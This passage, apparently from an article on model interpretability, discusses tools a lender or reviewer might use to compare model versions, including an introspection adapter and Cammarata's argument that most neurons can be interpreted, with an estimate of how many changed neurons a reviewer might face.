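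A lender could use such descriptions to compare two versions of a model by running both on the same question. But the translator learned from the activity of one version and might misread the new one after an update, so someone would have to test or retrain it first, as with any explainer that learns from the model it explains. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a tool that addresses updates more directly, the introspection adapter, which trains a model to report the behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning. Such a report could be what a reviewer wants, but it is still the output of a trained model, so the reviewer would need to check it against the model's answers.

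Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. Some researchers still seek full accounts of mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of a well-known image network, almost no neurons made sense to the people who first studied them. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis and thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

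If that is right, comparisons like Shone and Dunlap's should become much more useful, because a reviewer could see from a list of changed neurons what each one responds to. The list might still be very long. If training noticeably altered 1% of a model's million neurons, the reviewer would have 10,000 readable entries and would still have to work out which of them together changed a customer's answer.
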